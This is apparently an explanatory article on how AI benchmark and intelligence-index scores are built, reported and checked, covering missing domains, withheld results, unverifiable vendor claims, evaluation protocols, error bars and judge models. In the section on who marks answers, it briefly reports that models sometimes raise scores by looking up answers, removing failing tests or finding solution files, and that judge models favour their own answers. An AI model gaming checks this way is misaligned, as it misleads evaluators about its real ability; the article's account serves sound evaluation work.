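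The 13-point lead is also misleading because GPT-5's 57 covers all ten domains. A fair comparison would use the same seven for both systems, and the result depends heavily on which domain is the third one missing. If it is long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, GPT-5 gets 47 out of 70 on the remaining seven, or 67%, and the new system leads by 3 points. If it is mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks, GPT-5 gets 37 out of 70, or 53%, and the lead is 17 points.

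Each treatment is right for some purposes:

- **Zero** is right if the system lacks an ability that the index claims to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, who can normally see and hear, so they gave GPT-4 zero for both. Zero is wrong if the system may have the ability but nobody has tested it, because it then reports a failure that nobody observed.
- **An estimate** is reasonable if there is evidence for it, such as results on closely related tests. The assessor should label it as an estimate and give the range of totals that other plausible values would produce. With no evidence at all, the honest range here is 49 to 79.
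- **Leaving the domains out** is reasonable if they don't matter for the question, as when a law firm compares systems that will only ever read and write text. The assessor should then drop them for every system and call the result a seven-domain score, not an AGI score.

Even without its vision and hearing domains, this index still tests sight and hearing. Eight of the ten points for working memory require sounds, images or links between different senses, and two of the points for pattern puzzles are for visual puzzles. These and the two dropped domains account for 30 points, so a text-only system can't score above 70 however well it reasons. GPT-5 earned 10 points for vision and hearing and 2 more for visual and cross-modal working memory, so at least 12 of the 30 points by which it beat GPT-4 came from tasks that require senses GPT-4 didn't have.

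### Who should decide that a test doesn't apply?

If OpenAI could declare GPT-5's three weakest domains inapplicable, the model's score would rise from 57% to 71%, even though none of the remaining domain scores would be false. Excluding long-term memory storage (0), speed (3) and one of the domains where it scored 4 would leave 50 points out of 70. The assessor, not the developer, should therefore decide which components apply before anyone sees the results.

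*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts the fixed structure of the ten-domain score as a strength. The domains come from an existing theory, and nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision, so a system can't pass by doing well on only a favourable subset of them. But the theory is about people and doesn't determine how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight them or who certifies the result. Those decisions came later, and the paper treats them separately.

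Developers also have some control over whether a test can run at all. A company with a poor speech feature could leave it out of the version it sends to testers and then report that hearing doesn't apply. An outside assessor can guard against this by looking at what the company advertises. If it sells the system as a voice assistant, the hearing tests apply, and if it calls the system generally intelligent, all ten domains do. The developer still has to supply the facts about what its system can take in and produce, since it knows them best. (When a company builds an index around its own product, the opposite can happen, and the tests may hardly apply to anyone else's.)

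### How existing indices handle gaps

Artificial Analysis avoids most of the problem by limiting what it claims its index covers. It describes the Intelligence Index as primarily text-based and in English, and reports visual reasoning, speech and multilingual ability separately. A few components still contain images. In GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, models that accept images get images of the pages along with the full extracted text, while other models "receive text alone".

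This is close to counting the missing ability as zero, though a text-only model may still work out some answers from the words. The effect on the index score is small. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, the set of exam questions, include an image. Suppose a text-only model answers half of the other 728 questions correctly and none of those with images. It scores 36.4%, instead of the 50% it would have if Artificial Analysis left those questions out. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so the difference is about 1.4 index points. That could still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but it is far less than the 21-point difference in the AGI example.

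Artificial Analysis treats technical failures differently from missing abilities. It retries failed requests up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and doesn't publish results spoiled by persistent connection failures. But if every available service for a closed model blocks a question, the model may lose the marks. That seems fair, because a customer would be blocked too.

Epoch AI publishes a general score on its Epoch Capabilities Index only for models with at least four benchmark results. For an index in a single field, such as mathematics, a model also needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks, since results near the extremes reveal little about ability. The cybersecurity index is an exception because it uses many benchmarks that the general index does not, so a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one. Epoch AI labels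 such a model "No General ECI" rather than guessing the missing score.

### When developers withhold the weak results

Once a model meets the four-result minimum, Epoch AI's method estimates its ability from whatever scores exist. If the gaps are accidental, having fewer results makes the estimate less certain but doesn't push it up or down. But if a developer withholds disappointing results, the estimate will be too high, and its margin of error won't reflect that bias.

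Suppose an index is a simple average of published results, and a developer runs eight tests. On each test, the system scores above or below what its general ability would predict, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Publishing four results at random leaves the average unbiased, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Publishing the best four makes it about 3.6 points too high on average. If outsiders then add results from four other tests and publish them regardless of the scores, the bias falls to about 1.8 points. If they instead run exactly the four tests that the developer withheld, the bias should disappear.

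Epoch AI's minimum doesn't solve this problem, because a model with four flattering results would meet it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, and that relying on these alone could bias its estimates. Its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce that bias because their results appear regardless of how well the model did.

Epoch AI's method does stop a developer from raising its total by leaving out the hardest tests, where every system scores poorly. Leaving them out would raise a plain average, but Epoch AI's formula adjusts for difficulty, so a low score on a very hard test doesn't count against a model. To raise its score, a developer would have to withhold the tests on which its model did worse than its other results predict, such as a vision test for a model that excels at coding.

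Outsiders usually can't tell why a result is missing. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, reviewed published results in eight fields in August 2026. They note that "not reported" may mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it but didn't disclose the result, that it left the test out for strategic reasons, or that the test didn't apply. They found no Indian results in four fields, including cybersecurity and vision, and warn that silence isn't evidence of a missing ability. Their warning matters in practice because governments could use such reviews to decide which developers to fund. (Both authors work at an Indian government agency.)

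In one case, Agarwal and Jain could tell that the benchmarks did not apply, and they marked the results "not applicable" instead of zero. Varya, the Indian system they identified for video, generates videos, while the benchmarks test whether a system understands them.

Agarwal and Jain faced another gap in an index of their own, which rates how thoroughly developers and outsiders test each field, not how good the models are. Each field gets 0 to 2 points each for shared benchmarks, participation by leading global developers, independent checks and coverage of Indian models, for a maximum of 8. No global benchmark exists for Indian languages, so they dropped the participation part for that field and scored it out of 6. It got 2, which they rated "Low", and they warn readers to interpret this score separately from the others.

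The warning is good practice, and with only four parts it's easy to check how much the decision mattered. Counting participation as zero gives 2 out of 8, and scaling up the 2 out of 6 gives about 2.7 out of 8. Both are in the "Low" band, which covers scores of 2 and 3. Only full marks for participation would have raised the field to "Moderate". A developer with a gap in its own index could publish the same check in a sentence or two.

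### Profiles instead of a total

Another solution is not to calculate a total. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's scores in all ten domains alongside the AGI score, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to weighting the domains equally, arguing that a complete lack of memory is a more basic failure than a complete lack of speed.

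Google DeepMind's framework for measuring general intelligence (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has no overall score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

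Evaluators would first test a system on a broad set of private tasks, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results. The evaluators would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, and its profile would show both figures with their uncertainty.

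A gap in a profile affects only the faculty it belongs to and can't change a headline number. The human baseline also makes the figures easier to interpret than points on an arbitrary scale. But a profile doesn't rank systems unless one of them is ahead on everything, so journalists and buyers will probably keep asking for a total. The framework is also still mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and according to the paper, good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

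The two frameworks also list different abilities. Google DeepMind's researchers don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately across all ten faculties. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left speed out of their list, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%.

Even with a profile, assessors must decide which tests apply to a system. According to the framework, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. The framework leaves open how to combine the tasks within a faculty into one score. For a text-only system, an assessor would still have to decide whether "perception" includes the sight and hearing tests, and could again count them as zero, estimate them or leave them out. Scoring text, images and sound separately would avoid this, because the profile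 could then show a score for text and leave the other two blank.

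## When is a published percentage impossible to check?

Some developers publish a percentage with too little detail for anyone to tell what it is a percentage of. The ten-domain AGI score at least comes with a public list of tasks and points, so outsiders can dispute a grader's decisions.

Suppose a system solves 30 of the 100 tasks in a test. Experts solve 75 on average, and nine of the ten other systems solve fewer than 30. A judge rates the system's answers at least as good as a leading rival's on 60 tasks. The developer can truthfully publish any of these scores:

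| Type of percentage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 30 of 100 tasks | 30% |
| Share of a human score | 30 / 75 | 40% |
| Percentile among systems | Beats 9 of 10 others | 90% |
| Judge's rating | Wins or ties 60 of 100 comparisons | 60% |

The simplest percentage is the share of tasks solved, but partial credit can complicate it. On FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails an essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, a methodology page in Chinese. A score of 60% could therefore mean that 60% of the changes passed with full credit, or that 86% passed with the minimum.

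A share of a human score depends on which humans took the test and how the tester compares them with the system. For each level of a game in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize uses a rule that amounts to

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2,$$

with a cap of 1.15. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. So a total of 25% could belong to a system that finished every game but took twice as many actions as people.

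A score of 100% isn't what a typical person would get, either, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, then switched to the median player. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 30, the switch would raise the level score of a system that took 40 from 25% to 56%. In practice, the switch and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a point, but AI systems were scoring close to zero at the time.

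Percentiles depend on the comparison group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score in about the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this estimate compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Compared with people who took it in July, GPT-4 was in the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays, as Tech Brew (2024) reported.

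To check a score based on a judge's ratings, the reader needs to know who or what the judge was and which answers it compared. Snorkel AI describes a study in which language models running on local hardware correctly answered 88.7% of chat and reasoning questions. The open-ended chat questions had no official answer, so a reply counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as one from a leading model such as GPT-5. A weaker comparison model or a more lenient judge would have raised the score.

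### Reading the AGCI Benchmark closely

Blankline, an Indian company, published the AGCI Benchmark in November 2025 and ranked its own code editor, Dropstone, first at 37.8% "of human intelligence". Three leading models scored 12.4%, 10.6% and 8.7%. In *AGCI Benchmark Results*, Arron described Dropstone's score as relative to a human baseline of 100%. The benchmark covers seven "cognitive dimensions", including perception, memory and reasoning. Readers can find several problems in Blankline's write-up without access to the tasks.

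Blankline defines the scores both as percentiles among AI systems and as shares of expert performance, but they can't be percentiles. Dropstone came first, so its percentile among the tested systems should be near 100. Even if each total is a weighted average of percentiles on the seven dimensions, the totals for the group must average about 50, because the percentiles on each dimension do. In a group of four with no ties, the average would be 37.5 if a percentile is the share of the group that a system beats. The four published totals average 17.4. If Blankline used a larger comparison group, some of the other systems would have to score higher than Dropstone, but Epic Programmer wrote that Dropstone led every system evaluated.

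The percentage could be a share of expert performance, but then "of human intelligence" is the wrong label. If experts score 80 on a test and ordinary adults score 50, a system that scores 30 reaches about 38% of the expert level and 60% of the ordinary one. The seven dimensions a software company chose may also leave out much of human intelligence.

Blankline gives weights for only three of the seven dimensions, so nobody can recalculate the total, even from a full set of component scores. Suppose the other four dimensions share 40% of the total and a system's scores on them range from 10 to 60. The total could then vary by almost 20 points, depending on how Blankline divides that 40%.

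The 37.8% is also the best of five runs. Dropstone's average was 34.2%, and luck would produce about that 3.6-point difference if single runs had a standard deviation of 3 points. Blankline deserves some credit for publishing the average, since many developers don't. Dropstone would rank first either way, because even its average is almost 22 points above the best rival's score. But Blankline advertised the best run, although the average is a better estimate of what a user would get.

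The description of the test conditions is also confusing. Blankline states a limit of 32,768 tokens but says one rival has a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens. If the limit applied to everything the model could read, the rival could have used only about a sixth of its window. The limit may have applied only to each answer or each session, or the rival may have been tested under different conditions. Blankline would need to state which, because results on a test of long-term memory depend heavily on how much earlier text a system can access.

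One of the few statistics that readers can check for themselves is also wrong, or at least unexplained. Blankline gives the standard deviation of the scores as 11.3. For the four published scores, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(37.8-17.4)^2+(12.4-17.4)^2+(10.6-17.4)^2+(8.7-17.4)^2}{4}} \approx 11.9.$$

Dividing by three instead of four, as statisticians do when they treat the scores as a sample, gives 13.7. Replacing Dropstone's best run with its average gives 10.3 or 11.9, depending on the divisor. Blankline may have included systems it didn't list. The discrepancy is small and wouldn't change which system came first, but it means either that the published scores and statistic come from different calculations or that somebody made a mistake.

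These problems would matter little if outsiders could run the test. Epic Programmer called the benchmark "open for replication and critique", and Blankline described the infrastructure as open-sourced in its write-up. But at the time, Blankline had yet to release it and planned to do so in the second quarter of 2026. Critics could read the method, but they couldn't replicate the result without the tasks and grading code.

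The tested product has also changed. Blankline scored a version of Dropstone that ran on an engine called D2, but by December 2025 it was describing a version with a D3 engine. Even an outsider who had the tasks might not be able to get the system that scored 37.8%.

### Does a memory test favour Dropstone?

Systems score higher on the AGCI Benchmark if they remember things from one session to the next. A language model has no record of earlier sessions unless its harness supplies one. Dropstone keeps a memory across sessions, which Arron presents as the foundation of the product. If Blankline ran the rival models without such a harness, they would have done badly on the memory tasks however capable they were.

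Memory alone could explain a gap as large as the one Blankline reported. Suppose tasks that span several sessions make up 40% of an index, and a bare model scores zero on them and 20% on everything else. Its total is 12%. If adding memory to the same model raises its score on the multi-session tasks to 65%, its total rises to 38%. These figures are invented, but Dropstone could similarly lead by 25 points without reasoning any better than its rivals.

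It's reasonable for Blankline to build a test of memory, since it has worked on the problem and could fairly point out that most tests ignore this ability. An assistant that remembers corrections is more useful than one that forgets them all by the next day, and people buy whole products rather than bare models. Hendrycks and colleagues also count long-term memory towards their AGI score. The problem is that Blankline calls the result a share of human intelligence, which most readers will take as a claim about ability in general.

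Two more sets of runs would make the comparison much fairer. Blankline could test Dropstone with its memory switched off, to see how much the memory adds. It could also give every rival a file for notes, or use the memory features in the rivals' own products. Publishing both sets of results, labelled as with or without memory, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, would show how each system performs in both conditions.

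### What Blankline published later

There is no clear sign that Blankline released the AGCI tasks in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it published a different benchmark, described in *Joule Index* (2026), which measures how much money and energy an AI system uses to fix software bugs. For that benchmark, Blankline promises a record of every run, including the costs and the changed files, so that anyone can re-score it. It also writes that a benchmark score nobody can verify "is marketing", and the 37.8% fits that description.

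The Joule Index is a big improvement in disclosure, but a score can be checkable and still not be very informative. Blankline ran three versions of Dropstone on three bugs, and all nine runs produced the same fix as the project's maintainers. The cheapest version cost $0.082 per task and the most expensive $0.857, so Blankline concluded that the higher price pays for computation and not capability. The results don't support this, because every version fixed all three bugs and the most expensive one might do better on harder bugs.

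In August 2026 the company relaunched Dropstone with another percentage. In *I would like to answer the question before you ask*, on Product Hunt, the makers claimed that "held-out transfer", which seems to mean applying earlier lessons to new cases, went from 0 to 100% on an internal benchmark. They hoped to publish more about the method. Without the number of cases, readers can't tell whether the 100% is strong evidence or almost none. A system with a true success rate of only 55% would succeed in five cases out of five about one time in twenty. To succeed in 100 out of 100 equally often, it would need a true success rate of 97%.

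Blankline says it doesn't use outside auditors because third-party audits "can be bought", and that it instead relies on its own adversarial testing and publishes the raw data. Publishing raw data could be an adequate substitute because outsiders could redo the analysis, but Blankline withheld the material they would need to do this for the AGCI score.

### Prothean's perfect score

The company Prothean Systems announced that it had surpassed artificial general intelligence and invited researchers to verify its work, but it hadn't published the code repository they were supposed to use. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as aphyr, therefore examined its claims using its posts, white paper, website demo and other public code.

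Prothean's main claim was that it scored 100% in 0.887 seconds on "all 400 tasks" of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test made of grid puzzles. The test has no set of 400 tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the official repository, has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, and the two private test sets have 120 tasks each. Prothean also stated, incorrectly, that the test has no training data.

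Prothean may have confused two tests. Its instructions linked to a nonexistent file in the repository of the older test, ARC-AGI-1, which has a public training set and a public evaluation set of 400 tasks each. If Prothean used one of those sets, a perfect score would mean little, because a program could look up the public answers. This is one reason ARC Prize reports record scores only on its hidden tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

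Kingsbury also examined Prothean's "transcendence score", which is a small composite index. It combines complexity handling ($C$), memory compression ($M$), "neural emergence" ($N$) and pattern recognition ($P$), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$T = \varphi\,\bigl(0.25\,C + 0.25\,(1-M) + 0.3\,N + 0.2\,P\bigr) \bmod 1.$$

$\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The weighted sum in the brackets is an ordinary average, but once it passes about 0.618, multiplying by $\varphi$ gives more than 1, and the score restarts from zero. A system with a weighted sum of 0.61 gets 0.99, and a slightly better one with 0.62 gets 0.003. A perfect system gets 0.618, the same as one with a weighted sum of 0.382. A published score of 0.5 could come from a weighted sum of 0.31 or 0.93, so readers couldn't interpret it even if every input were correct.

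The formula is nonsense as a measure of quality, but Kingsbury could show this only because Prothean had published it. The same is true of the demo on its website, which Prothean says connects two concepts by meaning. The demo's code counts the letters in the two words, keeps the last digit of the total and divides it by ten. By that rule, "love" and "hate" have a similarity of 0.8, while "cat" has a similarity of only 0.6 to itself.

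### What a reader needs

A reader who wants to check a percentage needs at least:

- What the percentage counts, with both numbers. "45 of 120 tasks" is much more useful than "37.5%". If the score compares the system with people or other systems, the reader needs to know who they were, how many took the test and how they scored.
- The exact tasks and their version. If the tasks are private, the developer should name an outside body that holds them and can run the test.
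- The rule for marking an answer, and the judge if a person or a model did the marking. The details matter, since tau-bench, the simulation of customer service, has counted empty responses as successes.
- The version of every system, with its harness, tools, memory and limits. ARC Prize warns that self-reported results often differ in their data and prompts, so they don't allow a like-for-like comparison.
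- The number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best.
- For a composite index, every component score, weight and rule for converting the scales.

For a single test, most of this fits in one sentence, such as this invented one: "Version 2.3 of our agent solved an average of 45.4 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (37.8%) over five runs, with two attempts per task and no web access." The percentage is the same as Dropstone's, but an outsider with access to the agent could test it. ARC Prize asks people who publish their own scores to state which data they used and how they tested the system, and to say that ARC Prize hasn't verified the result.

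Many self-reported scores can be checked even though nobody has checked them. In July 2026, a developer listed a result on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* of 99.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, at a cost of $400. ARC Prize says it can't confirm that such scores are authentic, but it requires submissions to be reproducible, so a sceptic could repeat the run for a similar amount. K-Dense, which sells an AI research agent, takes a similar approach in *Benchmarks*. It admits that scoring its own product is a conflict of interest, and says it publishes its prompts, its scoring and the results where a competitor won.

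A score that can't be checked may still be true, and so may a very high one. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% on ARC-AGI-2, not far below Prothean's 100%, and describes the method. Prothean's claim is false as worded, because the 400 tasks don't exist, but its program may have solved 400 puzzles of some other kind. Blankline's write-up of Dropstone contradicts itself, so some of its statements must be wrong, but the product may still remember as well as the company says. It may well beat the three rivals on tasks that span several sessions, but a buyer can't tell from the 37.8% figure.

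## What do independent evaluators do to make a score checkable?

Independent evaluators have to make most of the same choices as developers, such as which settings to use, how many times to run each test, and which person or model marks the answers. Careful evaluators make their scores easier to check by making these choices before they see any results and publishing them with the score.

### Writing the plan first

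An evaluation starts with a protocol, a written plan of which tasks to use, how to put them to the system and how to mark the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, explains the steps. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they set up the model. This stops them from changing the test once they know which model is ahead.

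In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) prefer to publish eight separate results, but they require anyone who needs a composite score to declare and justify the weights before scoring.

Testers need some trial and error with their instructions, because a model may misread one or refuse a harmless task until the tester rewords it. But if a tester keeps rewording the instructions until the score rises, some of the gain will come from chance successes on those particular questions. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

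This split makes the final score less precise on a small test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a final run on a quarter of them would use about 50. For a model that gets 85% right, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on the full set. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and for a test this small it would probably be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and save all 198 for the final run.

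### Running every system under stated conditions

Artificial Analysis publishes its instructions to the models, its limits on steps and time, and the patterns its software uses to find an answer in a model's reply. For GPQA Diamond, which used to be in its index, it tells the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A". If the model uses another format, the software tries eight other patterns and takes the last match, in case the model corrected itself. Correct answers therefore shouldn't be marked wrong because of their formatting.

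The company says it tests all models under identical conditions, but this means that it applies the same rules to every model, even though some settings differ. It sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer straight away and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends something else. It also lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. These differences are sensible because a setting that suits one model can make another perform much worse.

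The International Network says evaluators should always mark every system's answers in the same way, but may present the tasks differently to different systems if the aim is to find out the best each one can do. By that standard, both of ARC Prize's harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 are legitimate.

Even two independent testers can get different scores on the same tasks. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, sends each PDF directly to the model's provider. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images. The two also use different judge models. Artificial Analysis lists these differences and warns that the scores aren't directly comparable, so readers can see why two results for one model differ.

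Evaluators also need to say how they score tasks that fail for technical reasons. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with the test environments. If a model solved 334 of the 477 (70%), its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis always divides by 500 attempts and counts errors and missing attempts as failures. Connection problems can therefore lower a model's score, but nobody can raise a score by leaving out difficult tasks.

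The International Network advises evaluators to test a few items before the full run and compare the results with the developer's published score. A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model has set it up badly. The advice is good, but it can introduce a bias if evaluators look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's. They will then fix the errors that lower the score and miss the ones that raise it, so their results will drift towards the developer's. They should investigate a surprisingly high score just as thoroughly.

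### Keeping the questions private

A private test set makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but some sets are more private than others. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 "carry some risk of leakage", because ARC Prize has already sent them to commercial models. ARC Prize saves the fully private tasks for the final scoring of its competition. Testing a closed model on those tasks would mean showing them to the developer, so they can't be used to compare the best-known models.

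Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks for AutomationBench-AA, its test of work across business apps. When it revised its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it removed 600 questions that it had published. For CritPt, the physics test, it keeps secret which 40 of the 70 problems count towards the index. But a developer could still train for tests that make up 40% of the index, because anyone can download the tasks for HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and both Terminal-Bench tests.

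The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started its own testing programme, AITE, which uses data that developers don't see beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that any model compatible with NIST's interface may enter. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

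Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. This is a serious problem, given that Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of its FrontierMath problems. Publishing a sample helps a little. Artificial Analysis offers a small example version of AA-Briefcase, its test of business projects, so readers can see the kind of work involved but not whether the hidden tasks are sound.

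### How many attempts are enough?

Artificial Analysis gives models one, three or five attempts at each task, depending on the test:

| Component | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 657 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 396 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 210 |
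| CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 198 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 91 |

Most of the small tests have repeats, but the large ones don't. The exception is AA-Briefcase, which has the fewest attempts of any component. However, each attempt produces whole documents that go through many checks, so it provides more information than a single pass or fail.

With repeats, Artificial Analysis generally reports pass@1, so an unusually lucky run can't become the headline score. Repeats also make the score more precise, but only up to a point. With $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the standard error is

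$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}.$$

$W$ is the variation from luck, which makes a model solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. $B$ is the variation between tasks, some of which are much easier for the model than others. Repeating each task reduces only the effect of $W$.

Suppose a model always solves a third of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Then $B$ is 0.167 and $W$ is 0.083. The standard error is 6.2 points with one attempt per task and 5.4 with three, and it would never fall below 5.0 however often the evaluator repeated the test. Adding tasks reduces the error more than repeating the same ones, though someone has to write the new tasks. One attempt at each of 198 similar tasks would take as many runs as three attempts at each of 66, but the standard error would be 3.6 points instead of 5.4.

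### Is a two-point lead real?

If a model answers 85% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, and the tester runs the test once, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{198}} \approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 80% to 90%.

If a second model gets 87%, it has answered four more questions correctly, 172 instead of 168. If the two models had taken separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, and equally good models would score at least two points apart more than half the time.

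In practice both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of four questions on a single run still can't reach the usual 5% standard for significance. The best case for the second model is that the two differ on only four questions and it gets all four right. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

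The International Network recommends that evaluators work out how many questions they need before they begin. If two models answered separate sets of questions, a lead of 87% to 85% would become statistically significant at about 2,300 questions each. A tester would need about 4,700 each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point lead. AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, is the only one of the nine tests in the current Intelligence Index that has more than 2,300.

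Evaluators can learn more from the same data with a better statistical method. For its report AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading AI models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which can separate each system's ability from each question's difficulty. In many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to NIST, it also estimates how difficult each question is, which should help evaluators find questions that don't work as intended.

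An error bar accounts only for random variation, though. If the test leaked or the harness was broken, the true score could lie far outside the interval.

### Who marks the answers?

The system shouldn't be able to affect its own score. The International Network warns that models sometimes get high scores by looking up the answers online, removing tests they fail, or finding solution files left in the test environment. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis therefore runs the grading checks in a separate container the system can't reach. On FrontierCode, a scanner searches the record of each attempt, which scores zero if the model looked up the solution.

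The developer shouldn't do the marking either. Many tasks have no single right answer, so someone has to write the criteria, decide whether each report meets them, and choose a judge model if there are too many reports for people to read. A developer could make each of these decisions in good faith and still favour the style of answer it trained its model to give.

Judge models may have the same bias. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models answer questions about pictures. Eleven open models marked the answers, including their own, against reference answers. Because each model marked every conversation, the researchers could separate favouritism from real differences in ability and from a judge's generosity to everyone. For example, suppose the other judges mark 60% of a model's answers as correct, and the model is normally 5 points more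 generous than they are. Without self-preference, it should give itself 65%. If it gives itself 68%, the extra 3 points are self-preference.

All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The smallest model favoured itself by 12.9 points, and without it the average would be about 1.6. On a sample of 400 conversations, the majority vote of the eleven judges agreed with humans 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

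Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OPOR-Bench*, found almost no self-preference. Five models wrote reports on crises such as earthquakes and industrial accidents, and two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, graded the reports from 1 to 5 on 15 criteria. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own reports by 0.03 points and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02. Yu and colleagues called both effects negligible.

They seem to have compared the grades each judge gave its own reports with those it gave the other models' reports. That isn't a clean test, because a judge whose reports really are worse could favour itself and still look modest. Their published averages allow a better one:

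| Judge | DeepSeek-V3's reports | GPT-4o's reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 3.63 | 3.61 | 0.02 |

Both judges scored DeepSeek-V3's reports higher, but DeepSeek-V3 did so by a margin 0.04 points larger. That difference amounts to a self-preference of about 0.02 points per judge, or half a percent of the scale, which is too small to change Yu and colleagues' conclusion.

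The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Teja and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and the smallest, with 3 billion, was the most biased. Yu and colleagues used much larger models, but only two of them. One study also asked for a verdict of right or wrong on a short answer, while the other asked for grades on a long report. Weak judges probably favour themselves more than strong ones do, but these two studies aren't enough to establish that.

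The choice of judge mattered far more than self-preference in the study by Yu and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 gave the reports an average score of 4.02, and GPT-4o gave the same reports 3.62. A developer would gain 0.4 points by marking its own system with DeepSeek-V3 and copying its rivals' scores from someone who used GPT-4o. That is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models. DeepSeek-V3 was also a poor judge. Its grades on the questions about public opinion had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of human experts. Evaluators can catch a poor judge by having people mark a sample of the answers, as the International Network recommends.

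### How a panel of three judges works

For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards any one family of models. Each decision comes from a single judge rather than a vote, and the company divides the decisions evenly among the three. The same judge always marks a given checklist item, so the mix of strict and lenient judges is the same for every system.

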